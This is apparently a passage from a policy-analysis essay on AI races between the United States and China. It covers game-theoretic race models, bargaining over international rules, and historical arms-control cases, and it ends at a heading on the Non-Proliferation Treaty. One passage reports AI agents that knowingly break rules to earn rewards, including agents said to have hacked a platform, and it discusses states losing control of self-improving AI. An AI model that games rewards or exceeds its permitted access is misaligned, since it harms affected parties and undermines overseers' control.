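Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
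| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

Complete ignorance is the safest condition, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They thought it resembled the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories now test their models constantly, so the other two columns are more realistic. In the right-hand column, safety is lowest when the gap is small and well known, so the AI Index's finding that the best American and Chinese models are only 2.7% apart would be worrying there.

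Nobody has measured *e* or *µ* for the United States and China, so the percentages only illustrate how the model works. Even *n* is uncertain, because two governments may be competing, but Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries.

### When closeness, secrecy and safety research help

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

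exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, but 99% of the time if *m* is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a large increase in the chance of winning.

Learning about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. They expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. Openness about capabilities may therefore do harm if AI improves mostly through scaling up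 known methods, but it should help if progress depends on unpredictable discoveries.

The race to build the atomic bomb shows the harm secrecy can do. The United States did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb, and it continued its own work even though some scientists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

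Two other contributors to the RAND collection disagree about the speed of the race. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues partly supports Kreps on transparency, at least when the race is not too decisive, but it cannot be used to settle the dispute over speed because each state in it chooses only once.

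*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period each state can use it or wait. A state has the best chance of winning if it uses the most powerful version it can build, but that version also carries the greatest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A less powerful version is safer because the state understands it better. Once a state has mastered the technology, using it carries no risk.

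A close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader, depending on how the lagging state behaves. If enmity is high and its technology has a reasonable chance of working, the lagging state takes safety risks to compete. Catching up then reduces the danger, because it can get the same performance from a safer version. If enmity is only moderate, or its technology is poor, the lagging state holds back, and catching up increases the danger because it starts to compete. A long lead can therefore be safe, as long as the other state has really given up.

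Making a technology safer can also raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with low enmity (*e* = 0.3) and one state ahead, both states avoid the most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, and always use it if the risk is below about 17%. In this example, research that cut the risk per use from 21% to 16% would raise the overall chance of disaster from roughly 4% to roughly 17%. Once both states are using the most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the danger. This is a reason for caution about the joint safety research that Rendall and colleagues recommend, but it is a weaker reason when the states are bitter rivals, because they are more likely to be using the risky version already.

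Enmity is the only one of these factors with a consistent effect in the model of Stafford and colleagues, where more enmity never makes the race safer. They warn other countries against trying to manage the gap between two great powers by helping one side. Institutions that build trust, or rewards and penalties that discourage both sides from using a risky technology, may work better.

### Does the argument for racing defeat itself?

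In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answer proposals of this kind by accepting their assumptions and asking what follows for a race to superintelligence:

1. Superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
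2. States are rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A rival will therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and try to stop it by force or steal the results.
4. So large an advantage requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the AI. Losing control of a system that can defeat armies would be catastrophic.
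5. Even if the AI obeys, the few people who control it could overpower their own country's institutions.
6. Both states therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each will race only if it expects the other to.

The conclusion is a version of Jervis's Stag Hunt. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone, although their table reverses these two payoffs. By the formula in the previous section, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above 1/9. They therefore think an agreement could survive imperfect verification. But the threshold is low only because they give mutual restraint such a high payoff, which depends on premises 3 to 5.

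Fearon's chapter is the main challenge to the first premise. If he is right, the strongest reason to race disappears, but so does much of a rival's reason to attack. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI presents this as a dilemma. Either nuclear deterrence survives and the winner will not rule the world, or it fails and everyone is in grave danger whoever wins. Both versions leave out a large advantage that falls short of a monopoly, like the "subnuclear dominance" of Hendrycks and colleagues. A government could want such a lead without expecting it to provoke a war. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the dominant view in American politics is that the country should keep a general technological lead, and that this need not involve a race to superintelligence. Their argument does not show that such a policy is self-defeating.

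The second premise requires officials to take superintelligence seriously, but Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss it as science fiction because they have no experience of it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the think tank IAPS, collects reasons for and against the idea that China expects near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence. It defines near-total disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. If Chinese leaders expect neither, they have much less reason to attack.

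On the third premise, Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack. The rival might not recognize the significance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely given the buildings, chips and electricity it would need. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race must be so close that the leader has no time for safety.

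Even without these escapes, an attack is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to end an AI programme. But they think either country might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think sabotage would be relatively easy, and expect the threat of it to keep every state from trying for a monopoly. They also think states would break a treaty unless it were backed by force, whereas Katzke and Futerman want a treaty and see little need to enforce it.

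The fourth premise has more support. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a state that let AI improve itself at full speed would probably lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues point to current systems that knowingly break rules to earn a reward, including the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. This is evidence that developers cannot fully control today's models, but not that a future model would overpower a state. The premise also depends on how fast AI improves, because slower progress would leave more time for safety work.

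The fifth premise matters most to a government that says it is racing to protect democracy. An authoritarian government has less to lose from concentrated power, although its leaders might fear a coup by the people running the project.

As for the last premise, an example from Katzke and Futerman shows how easily restraint could fail. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider a Chinese success as bad as losing control, they will build it. Their decision then depends on how likely they think China is to build it.

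Rendall and colleagues argue against racing without assuming that superintelligence would be decisive. They warn that the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, and the winner might lose control of the AI. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, based partly on its public statements and actions. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China, including on Nvidia's H200. This is reasonable evidence against a full-scale race, but it can't rule out a hidden programme or a later change of policy.

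Some advocates of racing reply that a lead would make America safer. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety. According to Rendall and colleagues, this assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would actually use the time for safety. The model of Stafford and colleagues also suggests that a lead calms the race only if the other side is too weak to gamble. If American laboratories are six to nine months ahead, as Dan Wang estimates, China is unlikely to be that weak.

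### Would a racing state refuse common rules?

The models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues contain no treaties, votes or institutions, and no other governments that form an opinion of the racers. They therefore bear only on the first two steps of the claim. On the first step, the value of the prize is an assumption in all of them, so they show what follows if a state values AI very highly, but not whether any state does.

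A state that cuts corners on safety in a race may still prefer a rule that binds both sides. In the two-team race with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, where nobody knows any team's capability, each team's average payoff is 1/4, because it has a 1/2 chance of winning and, if it wins, a 1/2 chance that its AI works. A rule that forced both teams to be completely safe would double this payoff to 1/2. The known leader in the other example, with a capability of 0.8 against 0.5, would gain even more, because it would still win and its average payoff would rise from 0.3 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements of this kind as a way out of a dangerous race.

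By this logic, a leading state should welcome a safety rule that binds everyone equally. It may still refuse if it doubts that others would comply, or if the rule would threaten its lead by limiting how capable its AI can become. Many proposed rules on military AI restrict what systems may do, and in the models above, a leader has more reason to resist such restrictions than to resist safety standards.

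A few researchers also analyse agreements between competitors. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Both arrangements are bilateral or minilateral, so a race could push its leaders to cooperate with each other while leaving out most other states.

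## How a technological lead changes bargaining inside institutions

Most governments will never train a leading AI model, but they vote in the General Assembly, can block a text in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and can decide whether to adopt a leading state's standards. How much that state concedes to them depends partly on its outside option, or what it can get by acting without an agreement. A lead in AI can improve that option and also change what the state wants from an institution.

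### Why a powerful state joins an institution

Institutions make it easier for states to cooperate. In Robert Keohane's well-known version of this argument, summarised in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998), they help governments find out what others are doing, agree on what counts as cheating, and trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Institutions can also serve new purposes. For example, NATO members designed a system for sharing intelligence to watch the Soviet Union and later adapted it to terrorism (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005, *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*).

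A powerful state may also want others to believe that its aims are limited. Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* explains why such states often take coercive policies to international organisations. If an organisation's members have varied interests, its approval gives foreign leaders and their publics information about the state's intentions and the likely effects of its policy, which they can use to decide whether to support it. Approval from a group of close allies would be much less informative.

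*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) adds that a leading state can gain by restraining itself. A state that wins a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or use its temporary power to build a lasting order. The last choice works only if weaker states stop fearing domination or abandonment, so the leader accepts some limits on its own power. The United States came out of the Second World War more dominant than any previous victor, yet between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the UN, the Bretton Woods economic institutions and NATO. In return for accepting limits, it locked other countries into arrangements that suited it.

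A large lead in AI probably weakens the first motive, because a state that can search satellite images and translate intercepted messages by itself needs its partners' analysts less. But the lead won't prevent an accident in a foreign laboratory, so the state still has a reason to want rules for others. Thompson's motive weakens only if the state can manage without foreign support. Ikenberry's could even grow stronger, since he argues that a wider power gap makes the leader more able to lock in rules and gives weaker states more reason to accept them.

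Self-restraint appeals most to a leading state that expects its advantage to fade. A government that expects a permanent, decisive advantage has little to insure against. Its promises of restraint would also be hard to believe, because, as the political scientist Tingley points out, a state expecting to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Ikenberry thinks democracies can reassure others better, partly because outsiders can observe their politics and make their views heard. This openness helps less with AI, because much of the important work happens inside private companies.

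### When acting alone becomes cheaper

Erik Voeten modelled the effect of outside options on the UN Security Council in 2001. In his model, a superpower wants stronger action than some other permanent members do, and each of them can veto a resolution. But the superpower can act outside the Council, though doing so has drawbacks. If its threat to act alone is credible, the others may accept a resolution they would otherwise have vetoed, because a veto would no longer prevent action. The ability to act alone can therefore produce agreement on terms closer to what the superpower wants.

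In Voeten's model, a superpower seeks approval to act. Talks on limiting AI differ because other states are asking the leader to stop doing something, and if the talks fail, it can carry on without a rule.

A growing technological lead could weaken the agreements that the leading state will accept, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Rules on military AI run from 0 (none) to 10 (strict). The leader wants no rules, and each point of strictness leaves it one point worse off. Acting alone would also leave it worse off, through lost trade, help and goodwill, so it accepts any rule that is no worse for it than acting alone. The other states want the strictest rule they can get and make one final offer. If acting alone would leave the leader 6 points worse off, they offer a rule of 6 and the leader signs. If better AI makes the leader less dependent on them and that loss falls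 to 2, the strictest rule they can get falls to 2 as well.

Suppose the others refuse to sign any treaty below 3, perhaps because they fear that a very weak treaty would end the pressure for a better one. There is then no agreement when *k* is 2, so a growing lead first weakens the rules and then prevents agreement altogether.

The dilution depends on who makes the offer:

| Cost of acting alone (*k*) | Others make the final offer | The two sides split the difference | Leader makes the final offer |
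|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | No agreement | No agreement | No agreement |

In the right-hand column, the leader offers the bare minimum from the start, so its growing lead has no visible effect until the talks collapse. A text that stays the same for years is therefore weak evidence that the balance of bargaining power has not changed. A weaker text does not prove that the balance has changed, either. CCW members softened their mandate on autonomous weapons in November 2026, but an ordinary compromise between states with different views could have produced the same result.

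The other states may also misjudge *k*. Suppose they would sign any rule above 0, value each rule at its strictness, and think *k* is equally likely to be 6 or 2. The leader would certainly accept an offer of 2, which is worth 2 to the other states. It would accept an offer of 6 only half the time, but that offer is worth 3 to them on average, so they make it. If *k* is 2, they end up with no rule, even though the leader would have signed a rule of 2. Offering 6 is worth more to them on average than offering 2 whenever they think the chance that *k* is 6 is above 1/3.

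Misjudgements of this kind are likely with AI because capabilities are hard to measure. They could also produce the third step of the claim. A government that still believes *k* is 6 will see the leader reject a rule that seems to serve the leader better than acting alone, and may conclude that the leader opposes all common rules.

### Agreements that some members dislike

States can also want an agreement but disagree about its contents. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), studied broadcasting, telecommunications, radio frequency allocation and the observation of the earth from space. He describes the disputes as disagreements over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of agreements in which no state can gain without another losing. Some of these fields had common rules and others had none, and Krasner attributes the differences to the interests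 and relative power of those involved.

Governments could face the same problem when agreeing on a common format for reporting AI accidents. Any shared format might be better than none, but each government would prefer the one its own companies already use. The state that can most easily do without a shared format is in the best position to insist on its own.

Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), goes further, arguing that a voluntary agreement can leave some of its members worse off than before it existed. He attributes this to the "go-it-alone power" of states that can benefit from a new arrangement whether or not others join. Once those states set it up, the old situation is no longer available to the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country gets 5 from its existing trade. Its neighbours then form a bloc, and the country would now get 2 outside it or 3 inside. It joins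 freely but ends up 2 worse off than before the bloc formed.

Gruber's main example in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999) is NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. He writes that nobody bullied the Mexican and Canadian governments into it. They "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the arrangement but joined because they did not want to be left behind.

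A state with a lead in AI could use this power by offering chips and models to countries that accept its security standards. The remaining countries would find it harder to stay out as more of their competitors joined. Some governments may have joined Pax Silica for this reason, although a desire for secure supplies would explain their membership equally well. If Gruber is right, a group can gain members while resentment of its leader grows, so membership figures alone cannot rule out harm from perceived unilateralism.

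### When states care who gains more

A state with a technological lead might reject a rule that benefits everyone because it benefits a rival more. Joseph Grieco made this argument about relative gains in 1988. For example, sharing AI safety research might help both the United States and China avoid accidents, but the United States could still refuse if it thought China would learn enough to close the gap.

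Fearon argues that relative gains prevent a deal only when at least one state fears that the other will later use its larger gain for threats or extortion, and the two cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the current balance of power. If China stood to gain more from shared research, it could in principle compensate the United States with something else. Fearon sees little evidence that these fears explain the trade disputes Grieco and others studied. The governments bargained hard over their shares, but that does not mean they feared coercion.

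In 1991 Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each published a reply to the relative-gains argument. Snidal showed that concern over relative gains hinders cooperation most between two states, and that this effect shrinks quickly as the number of states grows, since a state that refuses to deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. Powell argued that relative gains matter when a state can turn them into a military threat, which depends on how much it would lose by using force.

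If Snidal is right, concern about relative gains should hinder cooperation on AI more in talks between the United States and China than in the General Assembly. But those two states often care about a rule in a universal forum mainly because of how it affects the other, so the larger membership may not help much. Powell's reasoning implies that nuclear weapons should ease the problem by making war extremely destructive, but that would not reassure officials who expect AI to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

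### Why a longer future can delay agreement

In Fearon's model, when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce, but each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms, which can delay agreement. Researchers often assume that this expectation simply makes cooperation easier.

Suppose two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. Each holds out for its favourite, although the delay hurts both, until one gives way. They then have to keep the deal in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a state can gain by cheating until the other notices. If they expect to interact for longer, cheating is less attractive because the punishment lasts longer. But each state also has more reason to hold out for its favourite deal, because it would benefit from that deal for longer.

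If the states do not settle immediately, the average delay is

*d* / [*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *d*)],

where *d* is the difference in value between the two deals, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the states' yearly costs of going without one, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. A low *r* means that they care a lot about later years. In Fearon's example, *d* is 1, both costs are 5 and *r* is 10%. The average delay is then one year, and there is a 63% chance of agreement within the first year. Changing his numbers shows what a longer future or an AI lead might do:

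| Change to Fearon's example | Average delay |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| The states care more about the future (*r* = 5%) | 2 years |
| One state's cost of going without a deal falls to 1 | 1 year 8 months |
| Both states' costs fall to 1 | 5 years |

These delays come from the least efficient outcome the model allows, and the states may settle sooner.

In a second version of the model, costs range from 1 to 2, and each state knows its own cost but not its rival's. When *r* is 10%, a state with a cost of 1.2 will hold out for up to 11 years, while one with a cost of 1.8 gives in after about 14 months. The state with the lower cost tends to get its preferred deal, which supports Krasner's view that power shapes the terms.

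Fearon's main historical case is American arms control policy in the 1950s. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He considered this superiority a source of bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Matthew Evangelista, a historian of the arms control talks whom Fearon cites, thinks most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon thinks Dulles wanted an agreement eventually but expected better terms if the United States waited. Fearon accepts that the difficulty of inspecting Soviet weapons was also an obstacle, but considers it less important.

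An American official who believes that China will fall further behind in AI could reason as Dulles did. By the same logic, a state whose lead is shrinking should settle before its position gets worse. A lead of six to nine months could support either policy, depending on whether officials expect it to grow or shrink.

Fearon's model also implies that some subjects are harder to agree on than others. Permanent rules on who may build the most powerful AI would shape the balance of power for decades, so states would have good reason to hold out for better terms. An agreement to report accidents for the next two years should be easier to reach. If governments think nobody could enforce an agreement, Fearon expects them to sign something vague or not to bargain seriously. Years of hard bargaining may therefore be a sign that governments think the agreement could be enforced.

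The model has only two states and two possible deals. Fearon concedes that compromise offers might bring quicker agreement, and that bargaining theory does not clearly predict how a longer future would affect talks that allow them. In larger groups, a state that holds out also risks exclusion. France and Germany threatened to exclude Britain when talks over the Single European Act, a treaty on the European common market, stalled. This threat would work less well against a leader in AI, because a limit on the most advanced models would achieve little without the state that builds them.

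### Why a leader might still accept common rules

Better AI could make a state more dependent on others, not less, as the example of the falling *k* assumes. American companies rely on chips from Taiwan and engineers from abroad. They also want foreign customers, and those that cannot get enough electricity at home may want to build data centres in other countries. If foreign partners threatened to withhold these things, the leader's cost of acting alone could rise from 2 back to 6, and the others could again get a rule of 6.

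The partners would have to be willing to carry out such a threat, however, even though it could hurt them too. A country that stopped selling chips to the United States would lose one of its best customers. Brooks and Wohlforth found conflicting evidence in case studies on whether other states can punish the United States in this way for acting unilaterally. They concluded that existing theory could not settle the question.

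The example also assumes that the leader wants no rules. If it wants rules that hold its rivals back, its ideal might be 4 instead of 0. With *k* at 2, it would then accept anything from 2 to 6, and the other states could have a rule of 6 even though the leader now had less to lose by acting alone. This fits Ikenberry's argument that leaders use institutions to preserve a favourable position, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the states that already had nuclear weapons. But weaker states may resist, and Ikenberry notes that they have a reason to wait for a better deal if they expect the leader's power to decline. Such rules might also fail Ruggie's test of multilateralism if they allowed the leader to do what they forbade everyone else to do.

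Many scholars argue that a leader should accept common rules because unilateralism seriously harms the leader, whatever the policy. Brooks and Wohlforth disputed this in 2005. They doubted that other great powers would form a coalition against the United States, because it was far away, already dominant and much stronger than any rival, and because nuclear weapons protected the others from invasion. That part of their argument is weaker now, because the gap between the United States and every other country in 2005 was much larger than the gap between American and Chinese AI is today.

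Brooks and Wohlforth also question whether breaking one agreement ruins a state's reputation in all the others. They quote Lisa Martin, who warned that the United States had largely destroyed its reputation for accepting limits on its own power, and that this would weaken multilateral organisations. They prefer the view of George Downs and Michael Jones that a state has many reputations, each attached to a particular agreement or subject. On this view, refusing to sign an AI treaty would make other governments doubt the state's promises on AI but would do little damage to trade or health talks. This limits the fourth step of the claim without refuting it, since cooperation on AI could still suffer.

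Brooks and Wohlforth separate objections to how a state acts from objections to what it does, without claiming that unilateral policies are wise. In the dispute over the Iraq war, the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, made clear that he would oppose an invasion even if the Security Council approved it. France also disliked the policy and had domestic reasons to oppose it, but it insisted on a decision by the Council. Governments that criticise a military AI programme may likewise object to the weapon itself, in which case they would object just as much if ten states built it together.

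## Earlier weapons: when leading states accepted or refused common rules

Since 1945 the United States has led in several military technologies that other governments wanted to restrict. The models of races and bargaining do not cover what those governments thought of the leader or what they did next, but the historical record does. Five cases bear on the claim: the Baruch Plan for atomic energy in 1946, missile defence from 1983 to 2002, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and the ban on landmines in 1997.

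### How norms gain acceptance

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for states, whether or not it is written into law. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages:

1. **Emergence.** People with strong views persuade a first group of states. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found the Red Cross and campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutrals.
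2. **Cascade.** Once enough states have accepted the norm, others follow quickly, often without any pressure at home. Their leaders want to belong, to look legitimate and to be well thought of.
3. **Internalisation.** States take the norm for granted and hardly anyone debates it.

Many norms never get past the first stage, emergence. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches the next stage, a cascade of adoptions, before about a third of states have adopted it. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, roughly a third of those that then existed, but about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a landmine ban reached 60 states, also about a third, in May 1997, and twice as many signed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had a theory of why this tipping happens. The one-third figure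 is a rough guide at best, because it is drawn from norms that had already succeeded.

Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's aim would fail without it. Britain and France were critical to a landmine ban because they made landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can cascade without every critical state, as the landmine ban did without the United States.

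Far more than a third of today's UN members (about 65 states) have voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons, but very few of them could build the most advanced military AI. A limit on such systems that left out both the United States and China would not cover most of them, so these two countries are probably more critical to AI rules than any state was to the landmine ban.

### States that defend the old rules

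Critics of the life cycle think it overemphasizes norms that succeed. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield (2015) called those who defend existing rules against people promoting new ones "antipreneurs". Antipreneurs have an advantage because diplomatic bodies decide slowly and many governments dislike novelty.

Bower and Lantis (2023), in *Contesting the heavens*, describe three ways in which antipreneurs work:

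- **Rhetorical.** They deny that there is a problem, pick at the technical details of a proposal or question its sponsors' motives.
- **Procedural.** They keep talks in forums that decide by consensus. The United States, Russia and China have all long insisted on such forums for arms control.
- **Behavioural.** They develop the weapon while others are still discussing a ban, which makes a later ban harder. Or they offer a small concession to take the force out of a more ambitious proposal.

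A government that does these things still attends the meetings and makes legal arguments, so it may not see itself as unilateralist. Other governments may disagree, especially if the talks go on for years without producing a rule.

The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that the effect of a dispute over a norm depends on what is disputed. Disputes about how the norm applies to a particular situation can make it clearer and stronger, while disputes about whether anyone should follow it are more likely to weaken it.

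### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, an earlier American draft had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Under Baruch's version, violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no Security Council member could veto.

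The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether disarmament or international control should come first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages, each one only after the matching stage of international control was in place. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed disarming first. His treaty would have banned atomic weapons and destroyed existing stocks, according to a telegram home from the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith. An international authority could come afterwards. The Soviet Union argued that fair talks were impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

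The order of steps in each plan favored the side that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have let inspectors study Soviet industry while the Americans still had their bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

American conduct outside the talks did not help. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch spoke, the US Navy set off an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll to test its effect on warships. In August Congress barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with any country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. A few months later Britain decided to make its own. Britain's decision is some of the best evidence in this case that perceived unilateralism weakens cooperation, because Britain was an ally with no quarrel over the Baruch Plan.

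Papers from Stalin's files, summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worried about how their position looked even as Molotov attacked the plan in public. On 29 October he told the General Assembly that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs. But a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, had complained that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals on the same ground and suggested adding permanent international inspection. Stalin approved the addition two days later.

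Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The Soviet accusation may have been sincere, but it also let Stalin deny the Americans any political credit while his scientists worked.

When the commission voted on its report at the end of the year, ten members supported it and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan. The belief that Washington wanted a monopoly did not turn most of the commission against the plan, but the one state whose agreement was essential held that belief. The Baruch Plan is also an awkward example of the second step of the claim, since the United States had proposed common rules and refused a version that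 would have required it to give up its monopoly first.

### Missile defence, from 1983 to 2002

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers and interceptors in space and cost about $30 billion over ten years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited such a defence. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed not to build nationwide missile defences, or to develop, test or deploy missile defences in space, so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation by the other.

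In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that would have allowed it to test space weapons based on new technologies. This is a clear case of a government wanting freedom to act because it valued a technology highly.

The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had already accused the Americans of trying to disarm his country. His fear had some logic, because a shield too leaky to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Reagan offered to share the technology, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied at the Reykjavik summit in 1986 that the United States would not even share its dairy equipment. The two men came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on keeping SDI in the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

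The case fits the claim well until February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles depend on an agreement about SDI. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December, and one on long-range missiles followed in 1991. Meanwhile, the US Congress had restricted tests in space, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov had argued that cheap countermeasures would defeat the system, much as Fearon now argues about AI. SDI probably became less of an obstacle partly because Soviet leaders came to doubt that it would work.

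The dispute came back in the late 1990s, when the United States planned a smaller shield against countries such as North Korea. In December 1999 the General Assembly called for the preservation of the ABM Treaty by 80 votes to 4, with the United States voting against and 68 countries abstaining. The United States' withdrawal from the treaty took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. However, START II had never entered into force, and the two countries had just signed another agreement to cut their warheads. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. In 2018 he presented new weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the withdrawal for them. By then Russia and the United States had so many other quarrels that nobody can say how much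 of the damage to their relations came from missile defence.

The effect on multilateral rules is easier to see in outer space. China and Russia have sought a ban on placing weapons there since the early 2000s, and they proposed a draft treaty in 2008 and a revised one in 2014. Bower and Lantis found that the drafts never reached formal negotiations, largely because the United States opposed them, although many developing countries supported them. They see the dispute as a proxy for an older dispute about missile defence. Chinese and Russian officials feared that the United States would put interceptors in orbit, while American officials thought the drafts were meant to constrain their missile defences and did nothing about weapons fired at satellites from the ground. The United States and its allies came to favour voluntary norms of responsible behaviour instead of a treaty.

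Bower and Lantis noted in 2023 that Washington had no public plans for space-based interceptors. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered their development for a shield later named Golden Dome, so the Chinese and Russian fear now looks better founded. But China and Russia could also be accused of self-interest, since a ban on orbital interceptors that left out ground-launched weapons would have suited them.

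Missile defence is weaker evidence than it first appears, for two reasons. First, in December 2001 George W. Bush's government gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty. It rejected the Kyoto Protocol the same year, so a general dislike of binding agreements could explain both decisions. Second, Bower and Lantis found that the core of American opposition to space rules hardly changed from one administration to the next. They connect this with a broader American preference for technological dominance and for general laws of war over bans on particular weapons. If that preference explains the refusals, we would expect the United States to resist limits on military AI even if it did not think AI was decisive.

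### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

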